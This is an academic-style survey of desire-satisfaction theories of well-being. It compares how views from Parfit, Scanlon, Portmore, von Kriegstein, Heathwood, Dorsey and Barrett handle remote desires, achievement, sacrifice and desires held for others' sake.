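The astronomer can't influence what the star is made of, so its composition can't strictly be the aim. The aim is to develop a correct theory, and the star's composition determines whether the astronomer has succeeded. Suppose an amateur reads about the theory in a magazine and hopes just as strongly that it is true. If the theory is false, the amateur's hope is unfulfilled, but the astronomer's career has rested on a mistake.

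Scanlon explains the exception by saying that success in a person's rational aims is one of the things that make their life better. An aim is rational, in his sense, if nothing about it gives the person good reason to revise or abandon it. There are far more worthwhile things than anyone could pursue, so people have to select some, and what a person has selected affects what counts as success for them. Someone who greatly admires a woman may have excellent reasons to want her struggles to end in happiness. But if admiration is their only connection with her, Scanlon thinks her fate makes no difference to the quality of their life.

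Scanlon uses the word "aim" broadly. A man can aim to be a good son without ever having decided to, and living up to an ideal such as honesty is a form of success even though it isn't mainly about producing results. The requirement that aims be rational also handles the case of Kate, who took a pill that made her want a tree to be red. Ease of fulfilment is not, in general, a good reason to adopt an aim, so a thousand new wishes about trees would not make her better off. The drawback for a desire theorist is that Scanlon's account isn't a desire theory, because whether an aim is rational depends on whether it is worth having, and wanting something doesn't make it worth having.

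Scanlon doesn't require the person to keep the aim. He imagines someone who starts a political movement, works for it for many years and then mistakenly gives up on it. If the movement later does great good, Scanlon is inclined to say that this makes the founder's life go better. If the founder has meanwhile joined an opposing group, and both causes are worthwhile, the success of either could benefit him. Which would benefit him more depends on such things as the time and effort he gave to each and how much he contributed to its success.

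### Commitment and contribution

A founder whose movement succeeds has usually both worked for the result and helped to cause it. A person can do one without the other, so the view that goals count has two versions. On the commitment version, a goal the person is committed to counts however it comes about. On the contribution version, the person's own efforts must help bring it about.

*Welfare, Achievement, and Self-Sacrifice* (Portmore 2007) describes someone who starts a company to get rich. The company goes bankrupt, but the founder then inherits millions from a rich uncle, and so becomes rich through a windfall rather than an achievement. Something similar can happen with a remote goal. Suppose Hana spends twenty years running a foundation that seeks a cure for the stranger's disease, and a laboratory that has never heard of her foundation finds the cure first. The stranger's recovery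 benefits Hana on the commitment version but not on the contribution version. The same question arises about goals that an AI system achieves on a person's behalf.

Portmore regards the commitment version as a restricted desire theory, which counts only desires that the person intends to fulfil. He reserves the term "Achievement View" for theories on which achieving a goal can benefit a person beyond any benefit from the thing achieved or from pursuing it. Simon Keller defends a strong view of this kind. As Portmore reports, Keller holds that achieving a goal is good in itself for the person, whether or not the goal is worthwhile, and that the benefit increases with the amount of effort that helped achieve it. People can have something as a goal only if they believe they can do something about it. Someone might want an immortal soul, for example, but can't make having one a goal.

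Keller adds, in a passage quoted in Dorsey's *First steps in an axiology of goals* (2011), that how strong a goal is depends partly on how far the person organises their life around pursuing it. Dorsey gives special weight to "global projects", which unify the story of a life through the person's own actions and decisions, and last for a substantial part of that life. Unlike Keller, he thinks a person can fall into such a project without intending to, as someone might become a successful accountant by accident. But going to church every Christmas doesn't count as a global project, because it explains too little of what a person does. By this standard, Hana's work for the foundation is a global project, while sympathy for a stranger is not, even if it returns every year.

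The contribution version seems to describe Hana's situation better, because she got what she wanted but her twenty years of work had nothing to do with it. If merely wishing for the recovery would not have made it good for her, it is hard to see why work that did not contribute to it would. A defender of the commitment version could still say that Hana is lucky compared with a woman who failed to cure a disease that nobody else cured either, though most of that luck belongs to the patients.

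However, the contribution version needs a way to measure how much a person has put into a goal. Portmore imagines Abe, who reasonably believes that he can achieve something he badly wants by pressing a button on his television remote once. It would be odd if getting it by pressing the button were much better for him than getting it as a windfall. Keller measures contribution by effort, but Portmore argues that this has strange results. On this measure, if two authors' complete works were equally long and rewarding, but one's came in more volumes and so required more trips to the library, it would be better to choose that author. It would also be better to do easy sums by hand than with a calculator, even if nothing else were gained.

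Portmore therefore proposes to measure what a person has invested by what they have sacrificed. He compares two athletes who train equally hard for an Olympic medal. Fred loves training and is happy to be away from home, while Greg dislikes training and misses his family. Greg seems to have more to lose if he fails, because his sacrifices will have been in vain. In another example, Dr. Smith neglects her family for years in order to cure people of Alzheimer's disease. She finds a cure but has a heart attack on the way to publish it, and the person who finds her destroys the only records. She dies a few days later, and nobody is cured. Portmore thinks this is a terrible misfortune for her, since she would not have made the sacrifices merely to discover a cure that helped no one.

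On his view, a good outcome can redeem a sacrifice, but it can at most make up for what the person gave up. This gives a more plausible result for the kidney donor than the additive theory did. Suppose the operation lowers her well-being by 30. If the stranger dies, she is worse off by the full 30. If the stranger lives, that success can make up for some or all of the loss, but she can't end up better off than if she had kept the kidney, however strongly she wanted the stranger to live. If it makes up for 20, she is still worse off by 10. The proposal is less plausible if success redeems the whole 30, because then donating doesn't leave her worse off at all.

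### Von Kriegstein's graded model

Most restrictions on desire theories divide desires into those that count and those that don't. In the paper that discusses the author and her readers, von Kriegstein argues that the two groups differ only in degree. Every theory needs to explain why some satisfied desires benefit people more than others, and he thinks an irrelevant desire is one whose satisfaction scores zero on the right measure of benefit.

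He supports this with five versions of the stranger case. In each, he meets a sick stranger and genuinely wants him to recover, and the stranger does. The versions differ in what von Kriegstein does about it and whether he finds out. He ranks the versions without giving numbers, so the scores here are only illustrative:

| What happens | His verdict | Commitment | Hedonic tone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
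| He never thinks of the stranger again | Irrelevant | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| He reads of the recovery in the local news and is mildly pleased | Somewhat relevant | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| He secretly helps to pay the medical bills but never learns the result | Somewhat relevant | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| He starts a research foundation and gives it most of his time, which plays a big part in the recovery, but he never learns of it | More relevant | 8 | 0 | 8 |
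| He does the same, learns of the recovery and is elated | Very relevant | 8 | 6 | 14 |

The model uses two scales because people can favour an event before or after they come to believe that it has happened. If they don't yet believe it, von Kriegstein calls their attitude a desire, and its relevance depends on their conative commitment, which is how far they act, or have resolved to act, to bring the event about. Idle wishes are at the bottom of this scale and firmly pursued goals are at the top. Once they believe the event has happened, it no longer makes sense for them to try to bring it about. He then says that they take pleasure in it, and the relevance of this attitude depends on its hedonic tone, which is how pleasant it feels. He borrows Kagan's comparison with the volume of a sound. Very different experiences can be pleasant, just as sounds as different as a violin's and a drum's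 can be loud.

Only one of the scales applies to a person's attitude to an event at any one time, but which one applies can change. The founder in the last version scores on both because he has a committed desire before he hears the news and is pleased afterwards.

The model differs from the earlier sum of strengths and relevance factors. A satisfied desire now adds its degree of commitment, *c*, and a pleasure taken in something that has really happened adds its hedonic tone, *h*. The strength of a desire no longer counts. Von Kriegstein gets much more pleasure from Germany's victory in the 2014 World Cup than from the rise in life expectancy over the past century, but if he could have only one of them, he would choose the longer lives. In that sense he cares more about life expectancy, yet he thinks the football result does more for his own well-being.

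He chose the two scales because he thinks they measure how central an attitude is to who a person is, as someone who can be benefited or harmed. A committed desire is one of the person's projects, and a strongly felt pleasure reflects what they care about at a level below conscious judgement. Suppose he wishes for peace in Ukraine but does not intend to do anything about it. When peace comes, he judges that it is a good thing but feels no happiness. His commitment and pleasure are both zero, so he concludes that he is no better off, however sincere his wish was.

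In the version with the local newspaper, there are again two equally relieved readers, one with a true letter about a stranger's recovery and one with a false letter. On the model as von Kriegstein first states it, only the reader of the true letter benefits, because the other is pleased about something that has not happened. But von Kriegstein is unsure whether false pleasures are worthless. He suggests that people may partly enjoy thinking about the supposed event, which they really are doing. The reader of the false letter would then gain something, though less than the other reader.

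The foundation examples also leave it unclear whether commitment or contribution makes a satisfied desire count, because in them von Kriegstein both tries to help and succeeds. His model is a form of the commitment version. In a note, he says that a committed desire can benefit someone even if nothing they did helped bring about the desired event. Hana would therefore score the same 8 as the founder whose research led to the cure. Anyone who thinks she gained less than the founder has a reason to give contribution some weight as well.

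Von Kriegstein applies the model to Overvold's example of a father who dies to pay for his sons' education. He thinks the father is better off if his sons go on to do well than if he dies in vain. The death can still be a sacrifice, because the father loses all his other projects and pleasures. But if he is near the end of his life and has little else to look forward to, he may be doing what is best for himself, even though that isn't why he does it.

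### The encouraging words

Lukas thinks that effort doesn't make a remote desire any more relevant. In his example, curing the stranger becomes one of Parfit's central ends, and Parfit offers some encouraging words to improve the stranger's chances. Parfit then dies while enrolling in medical school to learn to do more. Years later, in a distant country, the stranger remembers the words. The memory lifts a suicidal depression, so the stranger takes the medicine and makes a recovery that wouldn't have happened without Parfit's words.

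Parfit wanted to bring about the cure, acted in order to do so, and succeeded. But he never learned of the cure, and it had no effect on what he did, felt or thought. Lukas argues that if this made the cure irrelevant to his well-being when he merely wished for it, it should still be irrelevant here. He concludes that a theorist must count both desires or neither. Lukas would count both. On his view, central ends usually matter more because people tend to want them more strongly, and because pursuing them gives rise to many smaller desires that are satisfied along the way.

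A defender of the contribution version could reply that Parfit didn't really achieve his aim. Von Kriegstein (2019), in *Succeeding Competently*, argues that an achievement seems to require competence and not just luck. It was very lucky that a few kind words had this effect so many years later. Defenders of the commitment version can't give this reply, because on their view it doesn't matter how the cure comes about. Even for the contribution version the reply is not enough, because Lukas could remove the luck by supposing that Parfit gave the stranger a standard course of treatment that takes years to work.

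A better reply is that the cure affects whether something in Parfit's life succeeded. This matters little in Lukas's example, because Parfit did little more than say a few words. Suppose instead that he had spent twenty years developing the treatment and died just before the first patients took it. If it cures them, his work achieved its aim, but if it poisons them, he spent those years on a disastrous mistake. Everything he did, felt and thought would be the same either way, but the success of the work seems to matter to how well his life went. If he had merely wished for a cure, he would have had no work that could succeed or fail.

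Kagan would object that the treatment's success doesn't change Parfit's body or mind. Scanlon agrees that something must affect a person's life to contribute to their well-being, but he thinks Kagan's requirement describes a narrower and less important kind of well-being. Lukas can't consistently side with Kagan, because he thinks the unseen collapse of Judy's institution made her life worse.

Lukas could say that the collapse was bad for Judy simply because she strongly wanted the institution to survive. Suppose that a man who has only read about the institution has the same desire, also with a strength of 9, and that he never hears of the collapse either. Both score −9 on that desire. But Judy seems to have lost more, since she gave the institution thirty years of her life. Lukas can explain this by adding that she also wanted those years not to go to waste. That is very likely true, but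 only someone who had done the work could have that desire, so his explanation also depends on what she put into the institution.

The comparison therefore supports the view that effort increases what a person has at stake. It doesn't show that the man who read about the institution loses nothing, and Lukas can still say that this man loses 9. The claim that a mere wish scores zero still rests on the original judgement about Parfit and the stranger.

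### Caring about what one cannot change

People have no power over some things they care about most. Von Kriegstein imagines that you have a friend with an incurable disease. You badly want your friend to recover, but there is nothing you can do. You also want new jeans and plan to buy them next week. If your commitment to buying the jeans is 2 and your commitment to curing your friend is 0, the model seems to imply that the jeans matter more to your well-being.

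Von Kriegstein replies that your friend's illness makes you deeply unhappy, and that this lowers your well-being on the scale of hedonic tone. If your displeasure scores −8, it far outweighs the 2 you get from the jeans. You would also be elated if your friend recovered against the odds. He considers widening the notion of commitment to include whatever you would do for your friend if you could, but thinks this would count your concern twice, since the model already includes your distress and your possible joy.

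This works as long as you know how your friend is doing. Suppose your friend moves abroad, you lose touch, and you go on grieving because you never hear that a new treatment has worked. If false pleasures are worthless, false sorrows presumably do no harm, so the recovery raises your score from −8 to 0. But if Parfit went on feeling sad about the stranger, the stranger's recovery would raise his score too, and the model would no longer imply that it is irrelevant to him. In von Kriegstein's first version, the score is zero only because Parfit never thinks of the stranger again. If false sorrows instead count in full, your score stays at −8 and your friend's recovery does nothing for you.

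Another difficulty is that von Kriegstein counts a resolution to act as commitment even if it is conditional. Suppose Amir and Lena care equally about a sick friend. Amir has resolved to pay for the friend's treatment if one ever becomes available. Lena has never thought about it, but she would pay at once. The friend then recovers without treatment, and neither of them hears the news. If Amir's resolution gives him a commitment of 5, he gains 5 and Lena gains nothing. It is hard to believe that a plan he never needed could make such a difference. The contribution version avoids this result because neither of them did anything to help, but it implies that the recovery does not make either of them better off.

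One could instead ask how deeply a person identifies with something, whether or not they can act on it. *Values, Agency, and Welfare* (Raibley 2013) discusses an approach on which it is good for people to realise the goals, activities and relationships with which they strongly and stably identify. Amir and Lena may identify equally with their friendship, so this approach need not treat them differently. But people can also identify with distant causes they never act on, and Raibley notes that disinterested values give rise to objections to the approach. The woman who cares more about the 29th century than about her own health might identify with the people of that century as deeply as Lena does with her friend. If identification is enough, the flourishing of those people could again make the woman's life go well.

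## Restrictions by the reason for a desire or the kind of desire it is

Two people can want the same thing equally strongly and yet seem to benefit unequally from getting it. Dorsey's example, which von Kriegstein quotes, is the desire to spend one's life travelling to the world's poorest villages to help vaccinate young children. For one person, this might be a lifelong goal on which the success of their life depends. Another might regard it as a sacrifice they want to make for moral reasons. Dorsey concludes that the object of a desire doesn't settle whether satisfying it benefits the person. If he is right, the Success Theory and the existence condition both fail, because they sort desires by their objects.

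Bykvist suggests replying that these two people want different things. The person with the lifelong goal wants to take part in the work, while the person making the sacrifice wants only that the children get their vaccines. Von Kriegstein doubts that this works in every case. Suppose a nurse once gave children in these villages spoiled vaccine by mistake and feels that she owes it to them to go back. Nobody else can make amends for her, so she wants to do the work herself, as an enthusiastic volunteer does. But she goes with a heavy heart, and it still seems a sacrifice.

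The nurse and the volunteer may differ in why they want to go, whether they think going is good for them, how much the prospect appeals to them, and for whose sake they are going. Philosophers have based a restriction on each of these differences.

### Self-interested grounds

Looking at a person's grounds for a desire is an old idea. Heathwood notes in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (2019) that Henry Sidgwick set out to consider only what a man desires for himself, not what he desires benevolently for others. Sumner considers a similar distinction between self-interested and disinterested grounds. He wanted apartheid in South Africa to end, and it did, but he doesn't think this made him better off. The explanation would be that he wanted it to end because it was unjust, not because he stood to gain. Parfit's sympathy for the stranger is disinterested in the same way.

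Von Kriegstein objects that "self-interested desire" can mean either a desire for something for oneself or a desire whose satisfaction turns out to be good for oneself. Sumner's desire about apartheid was not self-interested in the first sense, but it could still have been in the second. Many parents want their children to prosper. Some want this for selfish reasons, because they are living vicariously through their children, but surely not all do. Von Kriegstein thinks it would be a mistake to say that only the selfish parents benefit when their children prosper.

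### Judging that something is good for oneself

In 2012, Dorsey proposed replacing desires with judgements. On his view, what is good for a person is what they value, and to value something in the relevant way is to believe that it is good for oneself. Kelley (2021), in *The Welfare-Nihilist Arguments Against Judgment Subjectivism*, explains that Dorsey starts from the requirement that people must not be alienated from what is good for them. He argues that a theory can meet this requirement only by tying well-being to what people value, and not to just any favourable attitude. His example is a recovering addict who craves a drug but does not value taking it. Dorsey thinks that a theory on which the drug is good for the addict would leave the addict alienated from their own good. Kelley states the resulting theory as follows, where *S* is a person and *x* is anything that might benefit them:

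*x* is good for *S* if and only if *S* would believe that *x* is good for *S*, if *S*'s beliefs about what is good for *S* were coherent and *S* had fully considered the relevant ways *x* might be.

The two conditions deal with muddled or ill-informed beliefs. Someone might believe that being a philosopher is good for her but that none of the things philosophers do are, and these beliefs conflict. Someone else might believe that being a philosopher is good for him only because he expects fame and fortune, and he would change his mind if he knew what the job was like.

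The theory gives the usual verdict on most remote desires, which is that satisfying them doesn't make a person better off. Dorsey values being a philosopher as something good for himself, but he might value the healing of a stranger's broken leg without regarding it as good for himself. Parfit presumably didn't think he would benefit from the sick stranger's recovery either, so on this theory he didn't. The theory can also distinguish the volunteer, who thinks vaccinating children is good for her, from the nurse, who thinks it is bad for her but goes anyway.

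Davies (2023), in *A new paradox for well-being subjectivism*, argues that views like Dorsey's have the further advantage of avoiding the "paradox of desire", although he then raises a new paradox. The old one concerns people who want to be badly off. If such a person's life is going badly, they have what they want. That seems to make their life go well, but then they don't have what they want.

However, people can also believe that things remote from their lives are good for them. Von Kriegstein imagines that Parfit wants the stranger to recover and also has the eccentric belief that the recovery would be good for Parfit himself. This doesn't make it more plausible that he benefits. Dorsey could try to exclude the belief as irrational, but it may fit with Parfit's other beliefs and survive any amount of reflection. If the only thing wrong with the belief is that it is false, Dorsey needs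 some other account of what is good for Parfit to call it false. Dorsey allows that he may have to add a restriction on objects, but that would bring back the kind of test his vaccination example was meant to replace.

Von Kriegstein also doubts that a judgement is the right sort of attitude to make things good for people. People are usually pleased when they hear news that they believe is good for them. If someone felt nothing and merely judged that their life had improved, the judgement alone would not seem to have improved it.

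Kelley objects to the theory with cases of people who make no such judgements. Felicity, a philosophy professor, became convinced as a graduate student that nothing is good or bad for anyone. She had a happy marriage, loving children, close friends and a distinguished career, and died at eighty-five in the way she had hoped. Since she never believed that any of this was good for her, and had thought the question through, Dorsey's theory implies that none of it was. Mallory reached the same conclusion in graduate school, but her captors later tortured her every day in a secret prison until she died. Dorsey doesn't discuss what is bad for people. If the theory treats harms as it treats benefits, nothing harmed Mallory, and neither woman's life went better than the other's after they stopped believing in well-being.

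Felicity's case is a serious problem for using such judgements to settle the scope of well-being. She has many desires about her own marriage and career, and a philosophical mistake about what they have in common shouldn't stop their satisfaction from benefiting her. People's opinions about which of their desires matter to their well-being may be good evidence, but they can wrongly include some desires and leave out others that do matter.

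### Genuine attraction

Heathwood keeps the desire theory but argues that the word "desire" is ambiguous. In the behavioural sense, people want whatever they are disposed to try to get, so anyone who does something voluntarily wanted to do it. In the other sense, people want only what genuinely attracts them, meaning what they view with some enthusiasm or pleasure. He illustrates the difference with a story by Justin Gosling. A man who has worked all morning is longing for a walk when a note arrives from a depressed acquaintance, and with a sinking heart he visits the acquaintance instead. He chose the visit freely, so in the behavioural sense he wanted it more than the walk, but it had no appeal for him. Heathwood thinks that only the satisfaction of attractions is good for people, and that the strength of an attraction is how much its object appeals to the person, not how readily they would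 choose it.

He supports this with four kinds of problem case, two of which have little to do with remote desires. One concerns compulsions, such as Warren Quinn's example of a man who is simply disposed to turn on any radio he sees. The other concerns prudence, as when a smoker who is quitting spends a miserable month resisting intense cravings, even though at every moment he does what he most wants in the behavioural sense of "wants".

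The cases closest to the scope problem involve ideals. You and a friend both badly want the last slice of pizza. You say you are full, and your friend eats it. You crave the slice all evening but never regret your choice, because you think it was selfless. Suppose your behavioural desire that your friend have the slice has a strength of 6 and your craving a strength of 4. If both count, you gain 6 − 4 = 2 by giving the slice away. If only attractions count, and your friend's having the slice doesn't appeal to you, you lose 4 and have made a small sacrifice. The same reasoning applies to the nurse who returns to the villages out of a sense of obligation.

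The remaining case bears less directly on remote desires. Lois is looking at a dinosaur skeleton in a museum when she overhears some visitors say how horrible it would be to be eaten by one. She agrees, and so acquires a desire not to be eaten by a dinosaur. If a desire's strength depends on what she would choose, this is one of her strongest desires all day. It is also satisfied, yet it hardly seems that the visitors made her better off by prompting it. Heathwood's explanation is that she knows it won't happen and can't get worked up about it. People might often be just as unmoved by a wish about the number of atoms in the universe. But Lois's desire is remote only in the sense that it is so unlikely to be frustrated. Heathwood thinks that if dinosaurs came back and she was frightened of them, escaping them would satisfy a real aversion and benefit her.

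Parfit's wish for a stranger's recovery passes Heathwood's test. The wish is strong and comes from sympathy, so the prospect presumably appeals to Parfit a great deal. If the attraction has a strength of 6, the recovery still adds 6 to his total well-being. The restriction excludes only wishes that people hold coolly, such as a wish for peace in a distant country in someone who feels nothing when peace comes. Heathwood says in a note that he solves the problem of remote desires elsewhere, without relying on this distinction.

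Heathwood also argues against excluding desires about others. Suppose you would be delighted to see your friend enjoy the slice of pizza and ashamed if you took it yourself. Then giving it away may well be best for you, even though you want to do so because of your ideals. A hedonist would count the pleasure people take in living up to their ideals, and Heathwood thinks a desire theorist should count the corresponding desires. The example is also a reason not to restrict the theory by the grounds of desires, since the ground is the same whether you give up the slice gladly or grudgingly.

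Heathwood doesn't think that winning a game of chess would be good for a being that desires things only in the behavioural sense, even if it was trying to win. Such a being would be truly indifferent to winning and losing, and would play as the chess computer Deep Blue did. Some might object that the win is obviously good for it, so the restriction excludes too much. Heathwood suspects that they are imagining someone like Spock in *Star Trek*, who does have feelings and even cries.

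### For whose sake

Barrett thinks the earlier restrictions overlook part of the structure of desire. Philosophers usually treat a desire as a relation between an agent, an object and a strength. He adds a target, the person or thing for whose sake the agent wants the object:

D(*A*, *x*, *s*, *t*)

On this account, an agent *A* desires, with strength *s*, that *x* be the case for the sake of a target *t*. For example, a woman who is up for a prestigious award might accuse her father of wanting her to win for his sake instead of hers. Her complaint makes sense, but the agent, strength and object of the desire cannot explain it. Whether he wants her to win for his sake or for hers, the father is the agent, the object is that she win, and the desire may be equally strong. The complaint must therefore be about the target.

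The difference can be a matter of degree. If you and a partner will share the credit for a project equally, you might want it to succeed entirely for your own sake, entirely for your partner's, or partly for each. Some desires may have no target, such as a desire that there be beauty in the world.

Barrett thinks that targets are psychologically basic, so nothing simpler explains what it is to want something for someone's sake. He argues that the distinction between means and ends can't fully explain targets, because people can want the same thing as an end but for different people's sakes. Suppose a friend's child is in danger, and you want the child to be safe, not as a means to anything else. You could want this for the child's sake, for your friend's sake, or for the sake of nobody in particular. Means and ends might still explain the case of the award. Perhaps the selfish father wants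 the award only as a means to enjoying parental pride, while the unselfish father wants it as a means to his daughter's happiness.

He also considers adapting Overvold's condition, so that a desire is for someone's sake when what is desired can't be the case unless that person exists. But then every desire that someone do their duty would be for that person's sake, and a defendant who wants the judge to be fair usually doesn't want this for the judge's sake.

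Barrett compares the target of a desire to its strength, which many economists define by a person's preferences between gambles and many philosophers treat as basic. Someone might likewise find a deeper account of targets. Barrett doubts it, but his solution to the scope problem works either way, provided that the deeper account doesn't rely on the idea of well-being. His solution is that *x* is good for *A* to the extent that *A* wants *x*, as an end, for *A*'s own sake.

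This makes the relevance factor *r* in the sum of satisfied and frustrated desires equal to 1 when the target is the person who has the desire, and 0 otherwise. If a desire has several targets, it needs a separate strength for each. Suppose the father's desire for his daughter to win has a strength of 4 for her sake and 2 for his own. If she wins, the satisfied desire adds 2 to his total, however proud of her he is. He may also gain separately from the pride.

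### Strangers, duty and sacrifice

Someone who wants a stranger to recover presumably wants it for the stranger's sake, so on Barrett's view the recovery does not make the well-wisher better off, even if they hear about it and still care. The same applies to the end of the war in Ukraine, which people usually want for the sake of the war's victims, or for no one's sake in particular.

The view also handles the repackaged desires that caused trouble for Parfit and Overvold. If Parfit wants to live in a world where the stranger recovers, but cares only about the stranger, he has changed the object of his desire but not its target, so its relevance factor is still zero. By contrast, the deceived businessman wants his wife to love him at least partly for his own sake, and an author usually wants readers for her own sake. The view can count both desires without settling whether a wife's feelings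 are part of her husband's life or a reader's opinions are part of the author's.

This view allows for self-sacrifice because a person's strongest desire may be for someone else's sake. For example, the accountant who reports her employer's fraud has a desire of strength 9 to do her duty and a desire of strength 7 to keep her career. If she wants to do her duty for the investors' sake, or for no one's sake in particular, only her desire to keep her career counts, and she scores −7. If she wants to be an upright person for her own sake, both desires count, so she scores 9 − 7 = 2 and has not sacrificed herself. Barrett finds this intuitive because being upright is then like any of her other personal projects.

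The same distinction can separate the two people in Dorsey's example. The enthusiastic volunteer wants a life of vaccinating children for her own sake, while the nurse wants to vaccinate them for their sake. But this may be too simple, because a doctor could make vaccination her life's goal without ever thinking of herself. Her goal also seems to fit Dorsey's description of one on which the success of a life depends, but on Barrett's view she gains nothing from achieving it unless she also wants it for her own sake.

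### Wanting the stranger cured for one's own sake

An obvious objection to Barrett comes from changing the target in Parfit's story. Suppose you meet the sick stranger and want them to recover for *your* sake. The theory now implies that you benefit if they do, which may seem as implausible as before.

Barrett replies that this isn't so implausible once the story is realistic. When people want things to go well for those close to them, they want it partly for their own sake. He imagines a parent who tells a child to wear a helmet and admits to wanting this selfishly, whatever the child thinks about safety. It would be odd to feel this way about someone you had just met, but perhaps you felt a deep connection to the stranger. In that case, he thinks, you might benefit from the stranger's recovery, as you would from your child's or spouse's.

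If a critic insists that there was no such connection, Barrett admits that his own intuitions are indecisive. But he argues that the desire then seems pointless and bizarre, like wanting to count blades of grass. He therefore treats it as part of the separate problem of worthless desires and leaves it to whatever solves that problem. Solutions could include distrusting intuitions about people with such unusual desires, or counting only desires that people would have if they were rational and informed.

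It isn't clear that the second remedy would work. Better information removes desires for things that aren't worth wanting, but here the object is worth wanting and only the target is bizarre. Someone could know all about the illness and reason perfectly well, and still want the stranger to recover for their own sake rather than the stranger's. The remaining suggestion is that intuitions about such people are unreliable, but Lukas could equally use it to defend the unrestricted theory against the wish about the atoms.

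The example of the parent with the helmet is also less clear than it looks. Parents who say that they want a child to be safe for their own sake may mean that they don't want to worry, to grieve or to lose the child's company. Those are desires for other things, all of them about the parent, so the remark doesn't show that the parent wants the child's safety itself for both their sakes. A clearer example would be a parent who expects no comfort, company or news, but who still wants the child to be safe for the parent's own sake. Barrett thinks such a desire is coherent. But it is hard to say how that parent would differ from one who wanted the child to be safe just as strongly for the child's sake alone, and the theory implies that only the first benefits if the child is safe.

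### Parents who want nothing for themselves

Von Kriegstein's point about unselfish parents applies to the targets of desires as much as to their grounds. He thinks a child's prospering benefits its parents even if they want it only for the child's sake. Barrett agrees that parents often benefit, but he thinks this is because people in close relationships come to want the other person's life to go well for their own sake as well as for the other person's.

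Suppose Rosa and Paul each want their son to thrive for his sake, with a strength of 8. Rosa also wants it for her own sake, with a strength of 3, but Paul doesn't. If their son thrives, Rosa gains 3 and Paul gains nothing, apart from whatever pleasure each takes in it. It seems odd that Paul benefits less from his son's success because his love is less self-interested. If their son fails, Rosa loses 3, and Paul, who loves him just as much, is worse off only because he is distressed.

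Barrett could say that Paul isn't a realistic parent, because part of loving someone is coming to have a stake of one's own in how they fare. This is probably true of most parents. But how much they benefit then depends on the desire they have for their own sake, which may be much weaker than the desire they have for the child's sake. A similar problem arises with Judy, who built up her institution partly for the good it did and partly for her own glory. If 6 of her 9 units of desire were for other people's sake, its collapse makes her worse off by 3 units. A founder who had worked for the same thirty years with no desire for glory would be harmed less, or not at all.

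A critic of von Kriegstein could answer that Paul can gain or lose only pleasure and peace of mind, and that more seems to be at stake only because parents are nearly always in touch with their children. Parfit judges that the first exile's own life goes no worse when an avalanche kills his child without his knowledge, which supports this answer. Anyone who shares that judgement has little reason to reject Barrett's verdict on Paul.

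### The charge of circularity

The idea of doing something for someone's sake seems to involve their well-being. Stephen Darwall, whose work Barrett draws on, holds in his theory of rational care that a person's welfare consists in what we should want for that person for their sake. Barrett's theory appeals instead to what people in fact want for their own sake. Connie Rosati objected that Darwall's account is circular. If wanting something for a person's sake just means wanting it insofar as it is good for them, we need to know what is good for people before we can use the account to find out.

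Barrett allows that the objection may succeed against Darwall, given Darwall's other beliefs, but argues that it fails against his own view. For whose sake a person wants something is a fact about that person's mind. You might, for example, want something for a friend's sake that does your friend no good at all. A critic would therefore be wrong to call the theory circular on the grounds that the desires people have for their own sake are simply the ones whose satisfaction is good for them.

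A subtler critic could say that wanting something for someone's sake means wanting it *as* something good for them. What is good for you would then be whatever you want under the description "good for me". Barrett doesn't think even this would be strictly circular, since it would explain well-being by the role that the idea of well-being plays in people's desires. He compares it to a crude relativism on which an act is wrong if most people believe it is wrong. Whatever its faults, that view isn't circular, because it explains wrongness by people's beliefs about what is wrong.

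Barrett grants that such an explanation might still seem deficient, so his main reply is that the critic has misdescribed what it is to want something for someone's sake. He imagines a parent telling a grown-up child who lives in comfort and debauchery, "I want you to be a good person", and adding that this is for the child's sake even if it makes the child worse off. The parent wants the child to be virtuous without thinking that virtue will increase the child's well-being. Barrett might also want, for a friend's sake, the friend's campaign for a local ordinance to succeed. Since the friend is campaigning only for the sake of poorer neighbours, Barrett's own theory implies that success would not make the friend better off.

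These examples are convincing as a reply to the charge of circularity, but they create a difficulty when the person and the target are the same. If a parent can want virtue for a child's sake at the expense of the child's well-being, the child should be able to want this too. Suppose the child takes the speech to heart and comes to want, for his own sake, to be a good man, with a strength of 12. Becoming one will frustrate other desires that he has for his own sake, with a combined strength of 10. He says he is giving up some of his well-being to become a better person. Barrett's theory implies that he is wrong, because he gains 12 − 10 = 2. It also implies that the stronger his desire to be good for his own sake, the more he benefits from satisfying it, even if he never wanted virtue as a way of being well off.

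## Where the views part: loved ones, death and whether a line can be drawn

In the stranger case, most of the restrictions imply that Parfit gains nothing from a recovery he never hears about. They differ more on children, sports teams and events after death. In the first two columns of the table, the person hears the good news while they still have the desire, and the question is whether they gain anything beyond the pleasure of hearing it. In the last column, a parent tried hard but made mistakes that ruin the children's lives only after the parent has died.

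| View | Does a child's success benefit the parent beyond the pleasure? | Does a team's win benefit the fan beyond the pleasure? | Does the children's later ruin harm the dead parent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted theory | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Success Theory | No | No | Yes |
| Existence condition | No | No | No |
| Only goals count | Yes, if the parent has worked for it | No, if the fan only watches | Yes |
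| Only genuine attractions count | Yes | Yes | Depends on whether lost desires count |
| Only desires for one's own sake count | Only if the parent also wants it for their own sake | Only if the fan wants it for their own sake | Depends on whether lost desires count |
| Awareness and concurrence | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hedonism | No | No | No |

### Children and teams

Heathwood objects that Parfit's and Overvold's restrictions both exclude a sports fan's desire for their team to win. For many people, that desire is as much a part of who they are as many of their desires about their own lives. Heathwood points out that any hedonist would count a fan's pleasure in a victory, and he thinks a desire theorist should count the fan's desire for it too.

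The comparison is not exact, because the pleasure is in the fan's own mind, whatever it is about, while the satisfaction of the desire depends on what other people did on a pitch. A hedonist can count the pleasure without holding that the result itself matters to the fan's well-being. To see whether it does, we have to keep the pleasure the same and change the result. Suppose two old fans listen to a cup final on the last evening of their lives, and both die happy. The first fan's team won, and the second fan's team lost, but the second fan misheard the score. Say the desire for victory has a strength of 7 and the happy evening satisfies other desires with a combined strength of 5. On the unrestricted theory, the first fan scores 7 + 5 = 12 and the second scores 5 − 7 = −2. On the Success Theory, both score 5.

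It is hard to believe that the second fan's evening was bad for them on balance. The first fan's evening was still plausibly better, because the second fan was celebrating something that never happened. A theorist could account for this by giving less weight to pleasures based on a mistake, as von Kriegstein considers doing, without counting the victory as a separate benefit.

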